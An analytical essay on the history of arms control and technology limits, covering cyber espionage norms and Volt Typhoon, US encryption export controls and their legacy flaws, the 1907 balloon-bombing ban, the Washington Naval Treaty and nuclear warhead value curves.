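Access to a foreign network is useful in several ways at once. Perkovich's *No Losers*, an essay on the future of arms control, gives computer code as an example of a technology that can serve spying, political influence or attacks on an enemy's infrastructure and armed forces. A hacker who gets into a port's network to read its shipping records may also learn how to shut the port down in a war. The hacker's government does not have to choose between these uses in advance, so a break-in can remain useful for as long as the access lasts.

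But hackers can lose their access, because software makers publish patches and each one may close a route the hackers were using. Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cyber Arms Control* explains that intelligence agencies and armed forces therefore keep searching for "zero-day" flaws, which defenders do not yet know about. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, used several. Using such a flaw in an attack usually reveals it, because the victim can study what happened. A secret flaw may be worthless within days of being discovered, whereas a missile in its silo still works after the enemy learns about it.

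To see how this affects the value curve, suppose a government has four separate ways into a power company's network, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving any given year.

| Years since the break-ins | Chance that at least one way in still works | Percentage points that a fresh way in would add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 94% | 6 |
| 2 | 68% | 32 |
| 3 | 41% | 59 |

A fifth way in adds nothing on the first day, so returns diminish as they did for warheads aimed at cities. But three years later, a new way in is worth more than what remains of the original four. This example assumes that each way in fails independently. If one software update could close all four, the government would need replacements even sooner. AI models that find software flaws could speed up both patching and replacement.

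Returns can also rise for a while, because one break-in may make the next easier. Hackers can use a hijacked router to disguise their location, or take over a system that manages many other machines. Returns should eventually fall as hackers run out of important networks, but a large country has many of them.

The shape of the value curve therefore depends on who wants the access. A commander who wants to be able to disable one port needs reliable access to that port's networks and gains little from a second way in. An intelligence service wants new information every month from thousands of places, so the value of additional access may level off very slowly. Both would gradually lose the access they already have if their government stopped breaking into networks, whereas a cap on warheads lets each side keep its warheads.

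### The Obama–Xi agreement

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict spying on governments and armed forces.

The American security company FireEye then checked its own records on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of break-ins active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

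MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports that the monthly figure had already dropped to 10 by the beginning of September 2015, so roughly nine-tenths of the decline came before Obama and Xi reached their agreement. A FireEye vice president thought China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. If so, the agreement was shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard.

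The timing does not rule out the possibility that the agreement had some effect, though. According to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), the decline was steepest in the summer before the summit, when American officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Governments may start to comply while they are still negotiating. FireEye suggested that China might instead have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

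The threat of sanctions came at the end of a longer campaign. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly traced years of theft to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers, and break-ins started to decline within a few months.

Military reform is at least as plausible a cause. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. The American indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired the Shanghai unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, a researcher in Washington, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army. Lewis thought that giving up commercial hacking cost China as a whole little but was "a huge loss for individual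 companies and PLA units". (The PLA is the Chinese army.)

The hackers may also have become better at hiding. They had once been careless enough to check their personal Facebook accounts through the army's hacking equipment. FireEye could see only what happened on networks it had access to, so it could have mistaken better hiding for a decline in hacking. But the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency, who had other sources, also reported a decline. FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent one. It laid off about a tenth of its staff that August and blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

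Some of the hackers changed targets, and security companies saw more Chinese spying on Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. Others kept stealing files that were hard to classify as military or commercial. FireEye described a group that collected files on navigational software from an American technology company. Such software could help an army or a manufacturer, so nobody could tell whether the theft broke the agreement without knowing who received the files.

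The improvement did not last. A 2018 review by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, summarised in Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, found that China was clearly or probably violating its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which chose its targets more carefully and hid its activity better. Segal argues that damage to the American economy is a better measure than the number of attacks.

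This history resembles the case that would best support the checking view, in which conduct becomes easier to detect while its value stays the same. Foreign designs were presumably as useful to Chinese companies in 2014 as in 2012, but by 2014 Americans had shown they could identify the thieves. Theft then fell, and it recovered once hackers learned to conceal it. The evidence is weaker, however, because Xi's reforms began at about the same time as the exposure and would have reduced freelance theft even if nobody outside China had noticed it.

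### Power grids and Volt Typhoon

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before the Russian invasion of February 2022. In December 2023 another attack disrupted service for some 24 million customers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone operator. The laws of war govern the two later attacks, so they are not good tests of a peacetime norm. But the 2015 blackout suggests that Russia was willing to ignore a norm its own expert had just accepted when the target was a country it was already fighting by proxy.

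China has taken a different approach in the United States. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, began breaking into infrastructure networks on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021. Its targets have included utilities, transport and communications. When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it judged with medium confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

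At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a Chinese foreign ministry official, indicated that the Volt Typhoon break-ins resulted from American military support for Taiwan. He did not directly say that China was responsible, but the Americans present took his remarks as confirmation, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*.

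American authorities broke up one of Volt Typhoon's networks of hijacked devices in early 2024. The hackers came to rely on another method, which researchers at Black Lotus Labs call "Silent Train". *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the hackers link hijacked routers and other devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average and then take it apart. They can build a new chain in less than two minutes, so investigators have no fixed network to seize. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and rail organisations, and warns that it has not seen everything. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities were among those affected.

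These reports describe access rather than blackouts. The prospect of American retaliation may deter China, but China also has reason to wait because cyber tools are perishable. If it turned off the power in an American city, defenders would find and close the routes it had used, leaving it with fewer for a war over Taiwan. So in peacetime, China already has good reason to postpone the attacks that the UN norm is meant to prevent. The norm does much less to stop China from keeping its access, which it apparently wants to do.

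### Why no treaty limits cyber weapons

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, give four reasons for the absence of such agreements:

1. **Governments cannot measure one another's strength.** They can count warheads, but they can copy and recreate code indefinitely, and many cyber weapons work only against one particular system. Skill would be a better measure, but nobody knows how to write a treaty that limits it.
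2. **They cannot predict what the weapons will do.** Methods change with little warning, so a treaty could be out of date almost as soon as governments signed it.
3. **They cannot monitor compliance.** People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks.
4. **They would struggle to enforce a treaty.** A victim has to identify the culprit, persuade the other parties and find a proportionate response, often long after the violation.

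The third reason is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who searched a government's networks for weapons would also find their weaknesses. Spying is not an easy substitute for inspection, because a government has to break into a foreign network to see inside it, and the other side may think that an attack is coming. Satellites avoid this problem with missile bases because they can photograph them from a distance.

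Borghard and Lonergan explain why limits would be hard to write and check, but they largely assume that governments want them. A state that regards its access to enemy power grids as a wartime advantage might refuse even a perfectly verifiable ban.

Other writers think governments could limit how they use cyber tools rather than the tools themselves. Perkovich thinks states can at most agree to leave certain targets alone or to follow rules that limit collateral damage. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* points out that monitoring secret nuclear activity also once looked hopeless. Sensors on American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but arms control benefited only after its supporters designed agreements around what sensors could detect. Blackouts are easier to notice than quiet network break-ins, so the nearest cyber equivalent to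 those agreements would be a limit on causing damage, though it would not restrict preparations for an attack.

### High value or poor verification?

Cyber weapons are both valuable and hard to check, so studying them as a whole cannot show which view is right. Comparing two kinds of Chinese hacking is more useful. Americans publicly exposed both commercial theft and break-ins at infrastructure companies. The theft fell for several years afterwards, while the break-ins continued despite the exposure, the loss of a network and an awkward conversation in Geneva. If Lewis is right that the Chinese state lost little by restraining commercial theft, the difference in value explains these outcomes well.

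The comparison has weaknesses. The 2015 agreement explicitly banned commercial theft, but no agreement clearly bans China from keeping access to a power company. American officials also specifically threatened sanctions just before a summit that Xi wanted to go well. Later hackers hid so well that exposing them did not remove them. The case modestly supports the value view against the idea that identifying the culprit is enough, but it cannot show what China would do if the United States could reliably find and remove Chinese hackers.

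### The five questions for cyber norms

Chinese officials had publicly stated their interest in these weapons before the UN experts agreed on the norms. FireEye cites a May 2015 strategy in which the defence ministry promised to speed up the development of a "cyber force". This is good evidence that the ministry valued the capability highly, though it did not estimate what each addition would be worth.

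Private companies do much of the checking, and they are slow. Almost two years passed between Volt Typhoon's first known break-ins and its public exposure. In the contest model used earlier, delays of only a few rounds made cheating worthwhile.

Spying carries little stigma because nearly every capable government does it. The United States distinguishes between stealing secrets for the state and stealing them for companies, but few other countries do. Attacks on civilian power supplies are more embarrassing, and governments accused of them usually deny responsibility.

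Only two governments had to accept the 2015 agreement, whereas the UN forum needs a consensus of all its members. Even a UN consensus would not bind the criminals and contractors who can build similar tools.

Commercial hacking declined substantially, but the agreement probably caused only a small part of the decline. The norm on infrastructure has had no visible effect on Russia's conduct towards Ukraine, and China has kept looking for ways into American networks. Chinese hackers did become more careful after 2013.

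## Encryption export controls: a limit set at a threshold

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. For much of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the US government classed encryption products as munitions. When software companies began building encryption into ordinary programs, the government limited the strength of the encryption they could sell abroad. It dropped most of these limits in January 2000.

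### What one more bit is worth

A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. If the encryption method has no flaw, an eavesdropper can only try keys one after another. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, so finding the longer one takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Sixteen experts wrote this study, and thirteen of them had security clearances. The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine that tested 88 billion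 a second. At those speeds, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Computer of 1996 | Machine of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 700,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²⁰ years |

A 40-bit key is nearly worthless against an enemy who owns the 1998 machine. A 128-bit key keeps the message secure from that enemy, and a 129th bit would add nothing. The value of encryption therefore jumps at a threshold key length. Long keys also take very little computation to use, so users have no reason to stop below the threshold.

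The threshold depends on the eavesdropper's budget. An agency that can spend 1,000 times as much as a thief can search keys about ten bits longer, because each extra bit doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The threshold also rises over time. The National Research Council assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months, which would make any key about 1,000 times easier to find after 15 years.

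An eavesdropper loses access a little more gradually as keys get longer. On average a search succeeds halfway through, so the 1998 machine could find about 14,000 40-bit keys a day, one 56-bit key every five days or one 64-bit key every three years. An agency would lose the ability to scan foreign messages in bulk before it lost the ability to read a single important one. But software companies lengthened keys in large jumps, and when a customer replaced a 40-bit program with a 128-bit one, the agency lost both abilities at once.

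### From munition to retail product

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decisions. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to treat mass-market programs more leniently if their keys had no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council found no technical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could use keys of any length for financial transactions, because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system.

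Officials mainly wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, so that the NSA could keep reading foreign messages, and to monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their ability to eavesdrop in the long run. President Clinton added a concern about international criminals in his memorandum of 15 November 1996, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996).

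That memorandum moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed licences, and putting encryption software online where foreigners could download it counted as exporting it. The White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996), issued the same day, said that officials did not have to lift a control just because similar products were available abroad.

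The government also tried to get around the threshold by letting users have long keys while keeping its own access to encrypted data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government made it easy to export products with "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a user's key, and difficult to export products without it. For two years companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing it. Privacy campaigners objected that the police would be able to read too much.

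Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in February 1995 by suing for the right to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had sent to the State Department in 1992. A district judge found in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the US constitution. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled that the restrictions on publishing his code were unconstitutional, although it stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The court withdrew its opinion later that year, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and was still arranging a possible rehearing when the government relaxed the rules. The case put pressure on the government but did not by itself end the controls.

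Meanwhile, 56-bit keys were becoming less secure. Dr. Dobb's reported that on 8 June 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, denied that the FBI could break the Data Encryption Standard, the government's own 56-bit method. Less than six weeks later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation announced that its machine had done so in 56 hours. The machine had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build. By January 1999 a larger worldwide team could find a 56-bit key in under 23 hours, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999). The National Research Council had expected 56 bits to be good enough for most purposes for a decade, because only the most determined and best-funded organisations would be able to search that many keys, but a campaign group did it after two years.

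In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to lift controls on 56-bit encryption products and on mass-market products of up to 64 bits. The United States went much further on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) kept its ban on sales to seven countries that the State Department accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. That October the government made it easier to sell encryption products to governments in the European Union and eight other countries. Some American controls remain, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019).

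### Copies, competitors and cost

Officials could not tell a floppy disk of encryption software from any other disk, and a single copy that got abroad could be copied millions of times. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and somebody else posted it on an internet discussion group. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for possible breaches of the export rules but closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. In another case, the State Department let Philip Karn export a book with working encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

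The National Research Council thought these decisions looked ridiculous but had a certain logic. Having to type in the code was one more obstacle for an enemy, who might make mistakes. A good program was no threat to American intelligence with two copies abroad, but it might be with 20 million. So the controls could work without stopping every copy, as long as most people used whatever encryption came with their ordinary software.

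Critics also pointed to foreign products. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But it had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it had brochures, and the committee found serious weaknesses in several of the foreign ones, including a British product that accepted single-character keys. The Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Foreign competition was therefore still mostly a future threat in 1996, at least for the word processors and browsers that most people used.

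Nobody knew how much the controls cost American companies. The committee's estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The higher figures counted the full value of programs and computers that included encryption, although few people buy products such as spreadsheets for that feature. Some losses were clear. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

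### Did the controls buy time?

The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered comparable products with encryption built in. Supporters of the controls noted that much of the foreign traffic the United States intercepted was still unencrypted. But major powers used their own codes, which the controls could not restrict.

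The export limits also weakened encryption products inside the United States, where no law restricted their use. Netscape put only a weakly encrypted version of its browser online, because foreigners could download it, and sold a stronger version in boxes. Far more Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get. The FBI told the committee that the controls might well have slowed sales of encryption products within the United States. The fact that encryption was uncommon there too is therefore weak evidence that foreigners simply did not want it yet.

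The controls were probably a partial and temporary success, because they held back ordinary foreign users for several years. The committee wanted the government to relax but not abolish them, partly to "buy time" for its intelligence agencies to adapt.

### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the weakened encryption outlasted the rules that required it. Web browsers and servers use a protocol called TLS to agree on how to encrypt a connection, and in the 1990s its designers included "export-grade" options that met the American limits. Many servers still supported these options in 2015.

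One such option used 512-bit keys for RSA, a method that computers use to exchange other keys. RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones because an attacker can find the key by factoring a large number into primes, without trying every possible key. In the FREAK attack, which researchers disclosed on 3 March 2015, an attacker intercepted a browser's opening message and asked the server for export-grade encryption instead. Because of a programming mistake, many browsers accepted the weak key the server returned, although they had not asked for it. The attacker then factored the key and could read or change the data sent over the connection.

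In *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), Halderman and Teague report finding this weakness during an online election in Australia. The voting site loaded a script from another company's server, which still accepted export-grade keys. An attacker could have replaced the script and then read or altered votes. According to *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018), the two researchers simulated the attack on the practice version of the site, calculating a key within hours on rented Amazon computers. The server changed its key about once an hour, which would have made a real attack harder.

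*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a related flaw called Logjam. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a key over a public connection using a large prime number. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime, so an attacker could do one long calculation in advance and then break each connection quickly. Adrian and colleagues did this calculation for the most common prime and found that the attack worked on 80 percent of the servers that still supported the export-grade option.

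Careless programmers and administrators were partly to blame for both flaws, but the weak options existed only because of the export rules. Fifteen years after the rules were relaxed, those options endangered people nobody had meant to spy on, including American users.

### Denial is not mutual restraint

Encryption export controls differ in kind from a treaty that caps missiles or bans gas, because the United States and its partners tried to deny other people a technology they used freely themselves. Foreign buyers had promised nothing, so they broke no agreement when they found strong encryption elsewhere. The United States could not threaten to end a deal, which is the punishment that deters cheating in the contest model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricts who may have a technology, but the countries without nuclear weapons agreed to it.

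Much of encryption's value was also civilian and defensive. A bank that uses a longer key does not make another bank less safe, so restraint would not have spared them a costly race. Better encryption mainly hurt those who wanted to eavesdrop. Businesses therefore opposed the intelligence agencies on export controls, and American software companies had money and allies in Congress.

### What the threshold explains

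The threshold helps explain why no key length satisfied everyone. Keys seemed useless to customers if the NSA could easily break them, but allowing keys it could not break defeated the purpose of the limit. The National Research Council pointed out that this reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would rule out any agreed length.

The best the government could hope for was a key length that the NSA could break but thieves could not. If the NSA could spend 1,000 times as much as a thief, the range of such lengths would be about ten bits wide, and it would move up by one bit every 18 months. The government would have had to keep raising the limit and persuade customers that it had chosen the right number, without revealing what the NSA could break.

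Faster computers explain only part of the rise in the limit. Between 1992 and 1998 they justified an increase of about four bits, but the main limit rose by 16, from 40 bits to 56. Officials had set the original limit too low, given way to industry, or both.

Comparing hardware with software is a better test of the threshold explanation. An encryption chip and an encryption program can use the same key, so they have the same value curve, but the National Research Council judged that the controls had been reasonably effective for hardware and much harder to enforce for software. This suggests that the controls worked less well for software because it is easier to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws the same lesson, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) extends it to AI models that anyone can download. However, Lewis, in *H200*, doubts that even controls on AI chips gain the United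 States much.

Copying alone cannot explain why the limits collapsed when they did, because people could already copy software in 1992. Commercial demand grew as businesses moved online, which probably explains the timing. The threshold mainly explains why the government could not save the limits by raising them slightly.

### The five questions for encryption

Officials expressed the limit as a key length. Four years before the liberalisation, the National Research Council discussed the need to keep raising it, so the evidence about the shape of encryption's value does not depend on hindsight. The extent of the NSA's ability to break encryption remained secret.

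Compliance was easy to check for companies but not for individuals. A company that wanted lenient treatment had to encrypt test data supplied by the State Department, which checked the result against the correct answer. This test could not stop people from carrying encryption software abroad on a disk or posting it online.

Strong encryption carried little stigma. Officials warned about its use by criminals and hostile governments, but banks used it too. The decision about the book and the disk brought more ridicule on the controls than on the people evading them.

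The United States could impose the controls alone, but it needed other countries' cooperation to sustain them. The committee warned that a single country with weak controls could produce a serious competitor, because software takes less capital to make and distribute than most manufactured goods.

For several years, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than they could have supplied, and often sold the same weak products at home. After January 2000, they could sell strong encryption to most of the world.

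## Limits on weapons of high value: bombers, battleships and nuclear arsenals

American officials dropped most of their limits on encryption as more businesses came to need it, and governments had abandoned a limit on aerial bombing in much the same way in 1907. But value alone does not decide the outcome, because some limits on prized weapons have lasted for years. The leading navies capped their battleships from 1922 to 1936, and the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) kept some limit on their nuclear missiles for most of the half-century after 1972.

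### Bombing from the air

The delegates who banned bombing from balloons in 1899 knew that they were not yet giving up anything useful. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* records that the French delegate, General Mounier, wanted the ban to expire because better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war". Russia and Japan had both accepted the ban when they fought each other in 1904 and 1905, and neither bombed from the air. But they had only balloons without engines, and the enemy would almost certainly have captured any that crossed the lines.

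By 1907 France had tested bombing from airships, and Germany had reportedly done so in secret near Metz. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. According to *Peace Conference*, a newspaper report from that August, thirty governments supported Belgium in committee, five, including France and Russia, opposed it, and nine abstained. Germany's support depended on everyone else agreeing, a condition the German legal scholar Christian Meurer regarded as a polite refusal.

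Britain wanted the ban, and on 30 July 1907 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that the government would "be glad to support" one (Hansard 1907). At The Hague the British delegate, Lord Reay, argued that land and sea gave armed forces enough room to fight in. Several writers whom Royse cites suspected that Britain was acting out of self-interest, because it relied on its navy to keep enemies away and warships could not stop an airship on its way to London.

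The value view therefore needs refining, because a government considering a ban compares what it would gain from its own bombers with what it would suffer from everyone else's. Governments may support limits on even a very valuable weapon if they expect to be its victims. St Vincent had taken the same view of Fulton's submarine a century earlier.

British support achieved little, because the countries whose airships Britain feared did not join. The conference adopted the renewed ban, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907). The UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records that Britain deposited its ratification in November 1909. The declaration applied only to wars between its own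 parties, so it would not have protected London from Germany. It was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, and it remains formally in force.

A German airship bombed Liège early in the First World War. Germany later launched 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids against Britain, killing about 1,400 people, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The raids did little military damage, but they convinced British airmen that bombing could break an enemy's will. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. Governments were therefore protecting bombers because of the effect they expected, which was much greater than what bombers had achieved so far.

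Fear of reprisal did produce some restraint. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw. It argued that the 1907 rules protected only undefended towns, but it probably mattered more that Poland could hardly bomb Germany in return. Britain and Germany both valued bombers highly, yet they held back from bombing each other's cities for about eight months, until May 1940, without inspectors or a working treaty. That month German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, newspapers in the Allied countries reported 30,000 dead, and Britain began bombing military targets on German soil.

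Governments had also tried to limit the number of aircraft. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, describes talks at the League of Nations in 1926 and 1927 about how to measure air power. Some delegates wanted to add up engine horsepower, others the weight that aircraft could lift or the number of people in each air service. Each government favoured the measure that suited it best. Civilian aircraft were a further problem because an air force could convert them into bombers, and the talks ended without agreement.

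### The Washington Naval Treaty

Battleships were much easier to count. Most admirals also expected them to decide a war at sea, although an American test in 1921 had shown that aircraft could sink one at anchor. In February 1922 five countries agreed in Washington to cap the total tonnage of their aircraft carriers and capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers.

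| Country | Ratio for capital ships | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, barred the signatories from starting any for ten years. Scharre and Lamberth say that the signatories mainly wanted to avoid an expensive race. The United States abandoned eleven capital ships it had already begun and turned two more into aircraft carriers. The savings are hard to estimate because naval budgets were already falling after the war, Congress might have refused to fund the ships' completion, and some of the money saved later went into smaller ships.

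Even so, the treaty was a deeper limit than most of the bans in earlier sections. In 1928 Royse wrote that no state had ever voluntarily curbed an effective weapon "to its own disadvantage". The treaty fits that claim only because of those last four words, since the United States could probably have built the strongest fleet in the world but settled for equality with Britain. But whenever a state's rivals accept a cap too, one can say that the cap did not disadvantage it. On that reading, no mutual limit could ever count against Royse's claim.

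Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because of geography. If an American fleet lost a third of its effectiveness by crossing the Pacific, its 525,000 tons would be equivalent to 350,000, against Japan's 315,000. In the contest model used earlier, with m at 3, this would raise Japan's chance of winning from 18 to 42 percent. New fortifications on many Pacific islands would have made the crossing easier for the Americans, but the governments also agreed not to build them.

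The competition moved to ships that the treaty hardly restricted. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but let countries build as many as they liked, and navies were soon designing cruisers right up to the limit. Ford recounts that an attempt to cap them failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on the guns for smaller cruisers or on the number and tonnage of larger ones. Both governments were partly thinking of Japan, so a threat from a third country made it harder for two friendly ones to agree. They reached a compromise in London in 1930, which also limited destroyers and submarines.

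The treaty also capped carriers, but the cap left plenty of room for new ones because no navy had many. The United States and Japan both converted unfinished battlecruisers or battleships into large carriers. The treaty may therefore have helped navies develop the ships that would replace the battleship. Captain Fisher gave an extreme example of substitution in his introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*. If every country sank its warships, he wrote, the one with the most merchant ships could arm them and rule the sea.

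In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It left the London naval talks in 1936, Italy refused to sign the new agreement, and Germany was rearming. Japan then laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons. Ford observes that the last naval agreements bound only countries that had little fear of one another and left the countries they did fear free to build.

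By 1934 Japan wanted more from battleships, because it meant to dominate East Asia and might have to fight the United States to do so. Nothing suggests that they had become more valuable to every navy. In the contest model, Japan is the state that values the prize at 300 instead of 100. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that past agreements, including this one, mostly specify how a dissatisfied member may leave, not when the whole limit should end. Japan used that exit, and its rivals could not keep it in the treaty. But they had two years' warning and could see the shipyards at work, even if Japan managed to hide how large the *Yamato* was.

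### Where the nuclear curve flattens

Robert McNamara's Pentagon calculated in the 1960s how much of the Soviet Union different numbers of one-megaton warheads would destroy. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* reprints the results. The last two columns of the table below show each increase in destruction divided by the number of warheads added.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Industry destroyed (%) | Deaths per extra 100 warheads (millions) | Industry per extra 100 warheads (percentage points) |
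|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 65 | 21 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 74 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 77 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 79 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

These figures assume that Soviet cities had few fallout shelters. The returns shrink because the first warheads go to the largest cities. McNamara explained that beyond about 850 warheads, the attacker would be hitting towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Making bombs larger also brings diminishing returns. The area a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a one-megaton bomb destroys only about 4.6 times the area that a 100-kiloton bomb does.

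The curve for industry is nearly flat after 400 warheads, but doubling the attack to 800 would kill another 26 million people. The extra warheads add little military value only if the first 68 million deaths would already deter the Soviet government. McNamara's department assumed they would, and set the requirement for "assured destruction" at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department history describes this level as a judgement by the defence secretary, which the president and Congress accepted. The value curve therefore has a threshold that officials chose.

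Others gave similar numbers. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists Admiral Arleigh Burke's estimate that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union and General Maxwell Taylor's view in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would deter it. The Natural Resources Defense Council later arrived at lower numbers. Using 1999 populations and a model that includes firestorms, it estimated that 51 475-kiloton warheads could threaten a quarter of Russia's population and 124 could threaten a quarter of the United States'.

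### From saturation to caps

A government has to own more warheads than it needs to deliver. If half of its force survives a surprise attack and 80 percent of the surviving weapons work, it needs 1,000 warheads to deliver 400. If the enemy builds defences that stop half of the incoming warheads, the government needs 2,000. So missile defences can undo a cap on missiles, because each side has to add weapons to keep the same deterrent.

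The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended keeping the land-based Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles. McNamara rejected a defence meant to keep American deaths very low under any attack, because it would be very expensive and the Soviet Union could probably defeat it. His staff estimated that a heavy missile defence and new multiple warheads would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years, raising its spending on strategic forces by about 40 percent.

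By 1967 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than it needed to destroy cities. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* that year, McNamara said that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each. This surplus made limits easier to accept, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences to a few sites. The other, a five-year agreement, froze the number of launchers, leaving the United States with 1,054 for land-based long-range missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600.

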